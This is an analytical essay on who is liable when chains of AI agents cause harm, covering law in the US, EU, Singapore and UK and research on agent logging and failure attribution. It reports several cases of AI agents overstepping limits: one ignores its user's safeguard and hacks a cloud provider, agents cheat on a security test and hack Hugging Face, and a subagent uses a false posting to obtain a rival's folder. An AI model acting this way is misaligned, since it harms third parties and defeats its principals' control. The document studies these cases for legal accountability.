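California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The measure was mostly preventive. While the bill was pending, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, though Air Canada had tried it.

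Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. The law removes one defense, but victims still have to prove every element of their claim.

By its wording, AB 316 denies the defence to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so all three companies lose it. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of them does. The law does leave open which company pays, and each may argue that another was at fault. In the folder case, the shop owner could not blame the software but could blame the company that let its subagent hire strangers.

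The EU's AI Act mainly sets safety duties that regulators enforce, and it gives victims no right to compensation. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. Solicitors Journal notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

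Article 25 of the Act addresses supply chains. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, setting out the information and access the provider needs. This works for suppliers the provider signed up in advance, but it is hard to see how it would work for a company that an AI agent has just found, unless companies had to accept a shared set of terms before agents could find them.

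The revised Product Liability Directive is much closer to what Srinivasan wants. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, and lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several liable companies. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

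A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if it integrated or connected the component, or consented to someone else doing so. This raises a new form of Srinivasan's question about X, namely whether X has consented when its software makes the connection. X's lawyers would rely on the Directive's recitals, under which merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. The victim's lawyers would reply that X's own product did more than that, because it made the connection itself. No court has ruled on this yet, and the answer will determine how far along a chain of agents the Directive applies.

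The Directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used professionally. The rival in the folder case could not claim under it, because the rival is a business that has lost a commercial secret. The Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs most losses of that kind.

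### Singapore, the United Kingdom and a US bill

Singapore has published the most detailed official discussion of the problem, though it has no new statute. Between March and May, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their views and makes no policy recommendations. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases with some adaptation, but that victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong.

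The group tested this on an invented case. Alice asks her AI agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud company, whose service is down. Alice has told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic, but she is asleep, so the agent hacks the cloud company's servers. The hack causes further downtime and leaks other customers' data, which leads to identity theft.

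The group found a difficulty with holding each possible defendant liable. The firm that built the assistant may not have a close enough relationship with strangers to owe them a duty of care. The supplier of the browser tool can say that the tool worked as designed. Alice had added her own safeguard, and the agent ignored it. The group concluded that the harm could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

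Alice's case is easier than Srinivasan's because it involves only one AI agent, though several companies, and the firm that built the agent chose the model and tools beforehand. If negligence law leaves a gap in Alice's case, the gap should be at least as wide when the agent picks the companies itself.

The group also discussed strict liability shared among a defined set of companies. The victim could claim from any of them, or from one chosen in advance because it had the money or was closest to the harm, and that company would then recover contributions from the others. A law could cap the amount of liability or use "one-hop, two-hop" rules to limit how far it extends along the chain. On one reading, a one-hop limit would make a company responsible for the AI agent its own agent calls but not for the next one along. This limit would be easy to administer, but companies could easily avoid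 it by adding another agent to the chain.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body with government backing, is more confident about existing law. Its July 2026 legal statement covers accidental harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. The statement isn't binding, but courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier ones. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes contract as the main basis for claims between companies in a supply chain, and negligence as the basis for most other claims.

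Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe one of the statement's examples, in which a hospital trust uses a developer's defective AI tool. The trust remains liable to the patient and can then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. This model is workable for a chain that crosses companies as long as somebody near the victim owes a duty and can pay. The statement also covers cases in which several wrongdoers contribute to the same damage and nobody can show that the absence of any one of them would have prevented it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that a "material contribution" may then be enough.

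English law has gaps too. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, notes that UK product liability law covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Victims in England will therefore depend more than EU consumers on finding a deployer who was careless.

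In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill focuses on AI agents that consumers use for shopping and similar activities, and would require large platforms to admit them. A consumer's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, and the agents would have to keep records of their actions.

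Those records could help a victim trace a chain, but none of the aims that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) lists for the bill would settle how X, Y and Z should share a loss. The aims are access to platforms, loyalty to the user, privacy and freedom to switch between agents. A duty of loyalty to the user does not protect the stranger at the other end of the chain.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

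Srinivasan lists three possible rules without choosing between them. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full loss from any liable company, which then has to pursue the others. Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise.

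Suppose a chain of agents causes a $100,000 loss. The subagent's developer is 50% responsible, the deployer 30% and the orchestrating agent's developer 20%, but nobody can find the subagent's developer.

| Rule | Victim recovers | From whom | After the payers settle up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several | $100,000 | The deployer or the orchestrating agent's developer, as the victim prefers | Deployer $60,000, developer $40,000 |
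| Proportional | $50,000 | $30,000 from the deployer, $20,000 from the developer | No change |
| Presumption, not rebutted | $100,000 | The orchestrating agent's developer | Deployer $30,000, developer $70,000 |

In the first row, the court divides the missing $50,000 between the two remaining companies in the ratio 30 to 20, which adds $30,000 to the deployer's share and $20,000 to the developer's. Some courts would instead let whoever paid the victim claim only the other's original share. A deployer that had paid the full $100,000 would then recover $20,000 and bear the other $80,000. In the last row, the deployer owes its own 30% and the developer bears the missing share as well as its own, on the theory that its software let the untraceable company into the chain. A legislature could instead divide the missing share as in the first row.

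The example might make the presumption look more useful than it would be in a real case. If a court knows that the shares are 50, 30 and 20, the orchestrating agent's developer can use the same evidence to rebut the presumption, and the default rule then applies. If that rule is proportional liability, the victim recovers $50,000 after all. The presumption matters most when nobody can establish the shares, which is probably usual in a chain without good records. It also gives the developer a reason to keep such records, since it would need them to rebut the presumption.

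Proportional liability does the least for the victim, and the difference is larger than the table shows because someone has to prove each company's share. If expert evidence about three companies' software costs the victim $30,000, only $20,000 of the $50,000 is left. Under joint and several liability, the shares matter mainly to the companies, so they pay most of the cost of arguing over them.

The objection to joint and several liability is that a company can owe far more than its share of the fault. If the deployer in the example were also bankrupt, the developer would owe $100,000 despite being only 20% at fault. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason, though California still applies it to economic losses. But the victim was not at fault and had no say in who joined the chain, so it seems better for a company that connected its software to an untraceable partner to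 cover the missing share.

Gabison and Xian give a reason not to hold only the orchestrating agent's developer liable: the companies behind the subagents would then have no incentive to improve them. Contribution claims restore some of that incentive, but they only work against companies the developer can find. Any presumption therefore probably needs a rule about whose AI agents the orchestrating agent may call.

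### Krook's reforms and the Harvard scheme

Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that have become common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for systemic risks, meaning harm to whole societies or their infrastructure. Most of these proposals would create criminal offences. Fines go to the state, so the offences would deter companies without repaying the person in the $100,000 example. A stolen folder or a wrongly signed contract would also fall far short of a systemic risk.

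One of Krook's suggestions would work for compensation. It would adapt the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes an animal's keeper liable for the damage it does, to people who release AI agents. Krook worries that the keeper of an agent that had never misbehaved would escape liability, because they would not know it was dangerous. But the Act requires that knowledge only for species it does not class as dangerous, so a tiger's keeper is liable even if the tiger has always been gentle. Parliament could class some AI agents as dangerous too, such as those that can spend money and hire people. Courts would still have to decide who counts as the keeper of an agent that one company built, another runs and a third company's software has called.

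For developers, Krook borrows an idea from Australian law called systems intentionality, under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A developer that released an AI agent with hardly any testing could be reckless as a company, even if no individual employee was. This would help when the fault is spread over thousands of people in one firm, but less when it is spread over several firms, since they have no common system to examine.

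Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock names each combination after an animal.

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low danger | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an AI agent that spread false rumours about a programmer |
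| High danger | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an AI agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

A dog's owner pays for the harm it does, whether it is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but the pit bull also needs closer regulation. The scheme is most useful for separating danger from ownership, because they have different remedies. Better training makes a system less dangerous, while identification and registration make its owner easier to find. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse entry to any AI agent without identification, the equivalent of a dog collar.

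The right-hand column may contain fewer cases than it seems to. The agent that attacked the programmer, also one of Yao's examples, had an operator. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) offers, as one version of the wolf scenario, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Those agents were dangerous, but OpenAI owned them. The first agent seems more like a dog whose owner had not come forward, and OpenAI's agents seem more like a dangerous dog that had escaped its owner.

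Weinstock accepts that responsibility passes back to a person whose AI agent creates another AI agent, but expects that nobody will be able to connect cause and effect across thousands of layers. There may also be agents that people set running and forgot, which Weinstock compares to stray dogs. Someone presumably still pays for the computers they run on, so they may be traceable for longer than the comparison implies. If some agents can't be traced to anyone, passing responsibility back to a person won't compensate their victims. Weinstock suggests that AI agents might be sued directly, perhaps as a kind of corporation, but this would help victims only if the agent had money.

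### Objections to new rules

Members of the Singapore group worried that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market, because harm from an AI agent can spread more widely than harm from a defective appliance. The Solicitors Journal adds that deterring development now could delay the improvements that would reduce accidents. Both risks are real, but refusing to impose liability leaves the losses with people like the cloud company's customers, who gain nothing from Alice's booking. Capping damages or limiting liability to high-risk uses would address most of the concern about open-ended claims, though the worst-affected victims would lose some compensation.

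Some of the group also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. It does for any single accident, but over a year the careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay less. When several companies share a loss, the careful one can also be asked to contribute less.

Small developers have a stronger complaint about joint and several liability, under which a two-person firm whose subagent played a minor part in a large loss could owe the full amount. Large companies might respond by refusing to call small firms' agents. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by allowing a manufacturer that builds in a small firm's software to agree by contract not to recover its losses from that firm. The victim can still sue the small firm directly, but a victim with a choice will usually sue the company with more money.

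A rule that depends on finding someone who can pay also gives companies a reason to put risky AI agents into shell companies with no assets. Proportional liability makes this worse because the victim can't collect the shell's share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the shell's partners have to pay that share, so they have a reason to check who is behind the shell before their software sends it work. This fails if every company in the chain is a shell. To cover that case, a legislature could require proof of insurance before an AI agent may take work from strangers, as most countries do for cars on public roads.

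Insurers would find it hard to set premiums for these chains, because they work from past losses and there is little history for AI agents that hire other AI agents. Many losses might also occur at once, because thousands of deployers can be running the same model when it fails. Liability caps would make the risk easier to price, and a shared fund could cover cases in which nobody can find the responsible company. British motor insurers already finance such a fund for people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. It works partly because nearly every car has a number plate, which keeps untraced drivers rare, but AI agents have no equivalent of a number plate yet.

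## The view that responsibility depends on records and limits on authority

Some engineers and lawyers argue that no liability rule for AI agents can work until someone can show who asked whom to do what. They want records of what agents did, limits on what agents may do, and an identifier similar to a number plate, which lets a crash victim find the car's owner before anyone has worked out who was at fault. *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April 2026, makes the strongest claim: "No agent system can be accountable without auditability." A system is auditable in this sense if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to work out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

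The claim goes too far. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada without any record of how the chatbot produced its answer, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. The evidence a victim needs also depends on the liability rule. Under Lior's strict liability, the rival in the folder case would only have to connect the loss to an AI agent and the agent to its principal. Under negligence, the rival would also have to show who was careless, which usually requires a record of what each party asked for and received. Knowing who is behind an AI agent therefore helps victims under every rule, while detailed logs help them most when liability depends on fault.

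### How a chain could carry identity and authority

An AI agent's identity is useful to a victim only if it leads to somebody a court can reach. Srinivasan wants a verifiable standard that ties every agent in a chain to its developer. In the folder case, the developer might be the wrong company, because the subagent's deployer let it hire strangers. The identity should therefore name the deployer too. Tomašev and colleagues would give every AI agent and human participant an identifier with a cryptographic key. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. Someone still has to confirm that a real company holds the key, since an attacker can create any number of identities.

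The principal then signs a delegation, which names the principal and the AI agent and sets out what the agent may do. The shop owner's delegation might authorise the agent to look up the rival's prices in public sources by Friday and to spend up to $50. The agent would show the delegation to anyone it dealt with. *Auditable Agents* describes a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for digital tokens of this kind, which combine a signature with rules that software can read. The paper notes that the tokens cover only the authorisation, so they don't show what the agent did afterwards.

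When the AI agent delegates part of the job, it should pass on only the access that part needs. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. No agent in the chain can grant a permission it doesn't have itself. Permissions can also be narrow, such as allowing an agent to read certain rows of a database but not change them. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and any it has handed on.

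Narrowing the owner's permissions would not have stopped the folder job, because the subagent hired the courier with its own company's marketplace account and money, not with access the owner had given it. The owner's limits would bind the subagent only if that company had agreed to them, or if the marketplace rejected any post without a signed delegation that allowed hiring.

Every handoff also needs a record. Srinivasan's minimum record includes which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The record has to be hard to alter. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recompute all the later ones. If the company also signs the entries, outsiders can check them without relying on its systems. These methods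 protect entries only after they are written, so they don't stop a company from recording and signing a false statement.

The last safeguard is to make the AI agent ask a person before it does something irreversible. In the folder case, the request would have to reach someone before the courier set out and say plainly that a stranger was going to collect a folder from the rival's office. Tomašev and colleagues share Herbosch's worry that people who get too many such requests stop reading them. They also warn against putting someone in the chain who has no real control and is there only to take the blame, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

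### Google DeepMind's framework

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues published a proposed framework that combines these safeguards for markets in which AI agents and people bid for tasks. They report no tests of it.

One of its main concerns comes from the study of human organisations, where subordinates have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking about them. This range is wide for current AI models, because they generally comply with anything that does not trigger a safety rule. Each AI agent in a long chain may therefore act as an "unthinking router" and pass on a request whose harm depends on context that none of them examines. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request looks harmless but is ambiguous in context, and to question it or ask a person. A subagent that worked this way might have asked whose folder it was.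 They don't explain how to train an agent to do this without also making it question thousands of ordinary requests.

Under the framework, an AI agent should delegate a task only if it can check the result, and should otherwise split the task until it can. This is a sensible way to catch bad work, but it would not catch the theft, because the subagent could easily verify that the courier had delivered the right folder. Splitting work into small, checkable pieces can even make it harder to see what the pieces are for, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe in discussing fragmented plans.

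Liability in the framework follows the contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then A can hold B responsible for C's failure, and B can try to recover the loss from C. This rule is stricter than the usual tort rule on independent contractors, but it helps only people who have a contract with someone in the chain, and the rival has none.

Long chains would also have liability firebreaks, points where an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Software can't owe anyone money, so accepting liability has to mean that the company running the agent promises to pay, and that promise is worth only as much as the company's assets or insurance. Tomašev and colleagues describe accepting liability as insuring the user against the failures of subagents. The promise would protect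 outsiders like the rival only if a legislature or a contract extended it to them.

The second option may be useful in court because the firebreak would produce evidence about the shop owner's state of mind, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Suppose the subagent had stopped before hiring the courier and its request had reached the owner. If the owner had read a plain description of the job and approved it, they could hardly claim afterwards to have wanted only lawful research. A refusal would have prevented the theft and would also have been evidence of what the owner wanted.

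Firebreaks at every handoff would bring back the problem of habitual approval, so their placement matters. Tomašev and colleagues would make them stricter for irreversible acts, such as sending an email to an outsider, than for drafts. They also expect checks to take time and money, and worry that poorer users could end up without that protection. Competition would also push agents to skip checks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, including financial transactions. Hiring a stranger to enter someone's premises seems an obvious task to add.

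### Measuring whether a record is complete

*Auditable Agents* tries to make the quality of records measurable. An auditor should be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Even a long log can be inadequate if it lacks a necessary field. If a company requires a person to approve every hire, but its log has no place to record approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the company followed the rule.

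Two of the paper's measures concern responsibility. Each relevant step has a chain that runs from whoever carried it out back to the original principal. Attribution Completeness is the share of these steps for which the record shows the whole chain. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links the record shows, counting back from the actor and stopping at the first gap.

An invented log of the folder case might record three of the four relevant steps. The first entry lists everyone involved. The entry for the job post lists the subagent and the owner's AI agent but not the owner, and the entry for accepting the courier lists only the subagent. There is no entry for the collection.

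| Step | Full chain, starting with the actor | Links in full | Links recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's AI agent sends the task | AI agent, owner | 2 | 2 |
| Subagent posts the job | Subagent, AI agent, owner | 3 | 2 |
| Subagent accepts the courier | Subagent, AI agent, owner | 3 | 1 |
| Courier takes the folder | Courier, subagent, AI agent, owner | 4 | 0 |

Only the first chain is complete:

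Attribution Completeness = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

Attribution Chain Depth = (2 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.25

A perfect record would have a depth of 3. If every message between AI agents carried the owner's signed delegation, the log would show the full chain for the two middle steps. Completeness would rise to 75% and depth to (2 + 3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2. The log would then also show who posted the job and for whom, but the last step would still score zero because counting starts with the courier, whose act is not in the log.

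The company could improve its score by leaving that step out, without changing the record. The formulas let the operator of each deployment decide which steps are relevant, and if only the software's steps count, completeness becomes 100% and depth becomes 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.67. Completeness also gives every step equal weight, even though the rival lost the folder during the courier's step. An inspector who uses these measures should therefore ask for the list of steps before looking at the score.

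The paper offers some evidence that good logging adds little delay. It cites Aegis, a system that inspects each tool request before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model usually takes to respond. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. However, it recorded the immediate actor and the session but only part of the chain above them, so the test doesn't show how much overhead would come from recording the links missing in the folder case.

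Another method that the paper cites hides a statistical pattern in each AI agent's writing, so an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote what when logs are lost. In systems of four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87% of the text's tokens, or word fragments, to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it matched only 22 to 24% correctly, while other methods matched at most 4%. The group behind *Auditable Agents* built all of these tools and has not yet audited a complete system from start to finish.

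### Finding the AI agent that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, someone has to work out which step caused the harm. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have been testing whether language models can do it by reading logs.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first standard test. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents that gave wrong answers to practical questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours, and each was at first unsure about 15 to 30% of the cases. At best, language models correctly identified the agent in 53.5% of the logs and the step in 14.2%.

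Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map which steps relied on earlier ones and then trace suspected errors through the map. On the same 184 logs, this method found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted models directly, without a map. Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well on short logs, which average 9 steps, but found the right step in only 35.7% of long ones, which average 29. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log would change the score by more than three points. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar drop on long logs with the same model.

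| Work | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Who&When, long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, Opus 5 | Who&When, short | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, Opus 5 | Who&When, long | 63.8% | 29.3% |
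| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row comes from a newer test in which each run contains a deliberately inserted error, so the right answer is known. The newer test also seems to be much easier. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, one model given the whole log found the right step 69.7% of the time on the newer test, against 17.9% on the older one.

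Accuracy at naming the responsible agent makes these methods look better than they are, because a log usually involves only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one simple method named the right agent in 59.8% of long logs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. A company that had to pay because of such a finding could fairly object that the explanation was wrong.

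The contents of a log greatly affect how accurately a failure can be traced, and this is the best experimental support for the view that records come first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent received and produced. With these records, a model identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. More detail can also reduce accuracy. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant material first raised one method's accuracy on steps by 8.1 percentage points, to 50%.

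A finished log shows what happened before a failure but not what would have happened otherwise. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about cause needs a re-run from the same point with only the suspected factor changed. They also found that such a re-run is hard to get right. They restarted a simulated system from 24 saved states that appeared identical to the originals. The copies agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. A company that hopes to clear its AI agent by re-running it would need to have saved details like this in advance, and it would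 have no way to re-run a person such as the courier.

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied AI agents that handled simulated airline and shop customers. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step that re-running could confirm had made success impossible. On their data, a rule that always blamed the last step matched the labels 67 to 96% of the time, mainly because labellers mark a give-up at the end by convention. Several published methods still beat such rules on other tests, so progress in identifying the step responsible is probably real, though smaller than the raw scores suggest.

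Researchers also disagree about what makes an agent responsible. Suppose one AI agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent because it made the earliest mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker because the task could still have succeeded until the checker failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such ambiguity as normal and collects several experts' views of each failure, with their reasons. In the folder case, the same disagreement would be over whether to blame the subagent for its false posting or whoever should have reviewed it. The answer depends on who owed what duty, which better software can't determine.

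Investigators can use these methods to work out where to look first, but the methods aren't good enough to decide a case, particularly since the tests mostly involve failed tasks rather than harm to outsiders. The tests also don't include a chain of delegation that runs through several companies and a hired stranger.

### The state of the standards

Companies could agree on a common way to identify AI agents and log their actions before any law required it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that by June, NIST had named identity and authentication as a core research priority and had a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to systems with several agents. A concept paper is still far from a standard that a marketplace could enforce.

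OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has published conventions for logging an AI agent's actions, tool requests and decision points across a delegation chain. If different companies follow them, an investigator could read all their logs without first translating each one. The conventions don't oblige a company to keep the logs or hand them over.

Besides A2A, standards for how agents communicate include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, is working on how agents identify and find one another. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents, which Srinivasan describes as the first from any government. Srinivasan argues that identity has to come first, because a log entry can't be traced to a company if nobody knows whose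 agent wrote it, and that there is still no legal duty to use the technology.

### What a perfect record would leave out

Logs record messages and actions, but many legal questions depend on what someone knew. Three shop owners who typed the same instruction with different intentions would leave identical logs. An AI model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either, for the reason Cheong and colleagues gave.

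Courts often have to infer knowledge from documents, though, and a good log would give them more evidence. It could show that the owner opened a report mentioning the folder, or told the AI agent to leave its methods out. Evidence of approval is stronger if the request was clear and the person had time to read it.

Records also tend to cover only one company's activity. *Auditable Agents* lists as unsolved the problem of how several companies, each with part of a record, could produce a joint finding without any of them seeing the whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the monitoring behind each company's signed reports. Companies could also exchange hashes of their logs when the work is done, and disclose the logs only if a court ordered it. The hashes would expose later tampering but not an entry that was false from the start, and the company writing the entry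 may have the most reason to falsify it. Even a developer with full access to its own AI agents can't be certain that its monitoring captures everything important.

The gap in the record is harder to close for the human worker. A marketplace can log the posting and the delivery, but not what the courier believed. Tracking the courier's location and messages would add some detail, but it would burden the person who had the least say in the job. It seems fairer to burden the poster instead, by requiring a signed delegation with each job. The courier would then have a name to check, which RentAHuman's unreliable "human" label doesn't provide.

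Thorough logs are also a privacy risk because they can contain customers' personal data and companies' trade secrets. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. *Auditable Agents* suggests recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but acknowledges that it has not established which of these methods would keep a log useful as evidence. Specialised models might help a little, because a company could run a fairly small one on its own computers and keep its logs in-house. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model of that size, and it beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at naming the responsible agent in Chen and colleagues' test.

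Tomašev and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company running the subagent could prove that its software had followed a particular procedure and stayed within a budget, while keeping its methods secret. It could not use such a proof to show that somebody had really left the folder behind, because that depends on what happened in the rival's office rather than on a computation.

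Suppose all of this worked and the owner had wanted only lawful research. The record would show a lawful instruction, a subagent that wrote "left behind", and a courier who had no other information. The rival could find every company involved, and the owner would have good evidence of innocence. A court would still have to decide whether anyone was at fault for a false statement that no person wrote.

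## Who is at fault when nobody ordered the harm

Under Lior's strict liability, the owner or the company would pay whether or not anyone was at fault. A criminal court, or a civil court applying negligence, has to find some fault in a person, perhaps the one who gave a vague instruction. Some lawyers also ask whether the AI agent's own conduct can substitute for an intention that no human had.

### How far a vague instruction protects the person who gave it

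The owner who wanted the prices and did not care how anyone got them lacked the purpose that theft requires. A prosecutor could argue that this owner had a conditional purpose, meaning that they wanted the AI agent to steal if nothing else worked. American courts accept conditional purposes. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a carjacker who had meant to harm drivers only if they resisted. But an owner who never thought about methods has not decided on theft even as a last resort.

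Under German law, someone who sees a harmful result as possible and accepts it generally acts with intent. An indifferent owner is therefore more likely to be guilty in Germany than in England or the United States.

Recklessness is enough for some other offences. Suppose the courier forced a lock at the rival's office because the posting said the client had lost the key. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly damaging property is a crime, even when an innocent helper does the damage. An owner who saw a substantial risk of something like this and went ahead could, oddly, be guilty of breaking the lock but not of stealing the folder.

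Wilful blindness is hard to apply here because it requires the owner to believe that a fact very probably exists, and nobody has stolen anything when the owner types the instruction. An owner who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that the AI agent will steal doesn't believe that a future theft is highly probable either. Telling the agent to leave its methods out of the report is a deliberate step to avoid learning about a theft, but at that point the owner thinks a theft is unlikely.

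The doctrine fits better once the owner has received results. Suppose the owner receives a list of prices that the rival has not published, strongly suspects where it came from, and deletes the log unread. The theft is already over, so a prosecutor would need a different charge, such as receiving stolen property if the folder itself reached the owner. Repeated use also helps a prosecutor. If three earlier reports contained documents marked confidential, an owner who sends a fourth request in the same words has good reason to expect another theft.

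Civil law can require much less. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), a business is liable for acquiring a trade secret if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret by improper means such as theft. An unpublished price list can be a trade secret. The rival would not have to prove what the business's owner suspected, only what the owner should have concluded from the list and the circumstances.

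### Experiments on delegation and cheating

These gaps in the criminal law matter because people can take advantage of vagueness. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments suggesting that many people do.

In the first main study, 597 people took part in a die-rolling task. Each participant saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for every spot reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes got 60. One group reported their own rolls. The other groups delegated the reporting to a machine. Some told it what to report for each number on the die. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, which were honest, occasionally dishonest or always a six. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people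 could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, whichever method they were offered.

The two studies gave nearly the same results.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest when they delegated with the examples or the dial, which let them get a false report without specifying one. They had not predicted that honesty would fall from 95% to 75% when people delegated with rules. A participant who used a rule to cheat had to specify the false number, so delegation seems to make cheating easier even when it offers no deniability.

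The dial result is less alarming for ordinary users of AI agents than it looks. The rolls determined the honest payment, so extra profit could come only from false reports. Turning the dial all the way to profit was in effect a request to cheat, and a court could infer intent from an instruction that has no lawful reading. The shop owner's instruction does have a lawful reading, and so does "make me lots of money" in Krook's scenario of an AI agent that exceeds a lawful instruction. Courts could sensibly ask how much room an instruction left for lawful methods. A request to find out what a rival will charge next season leaves some room, while a request for the rival's internal price list by tonight leaves almost none.

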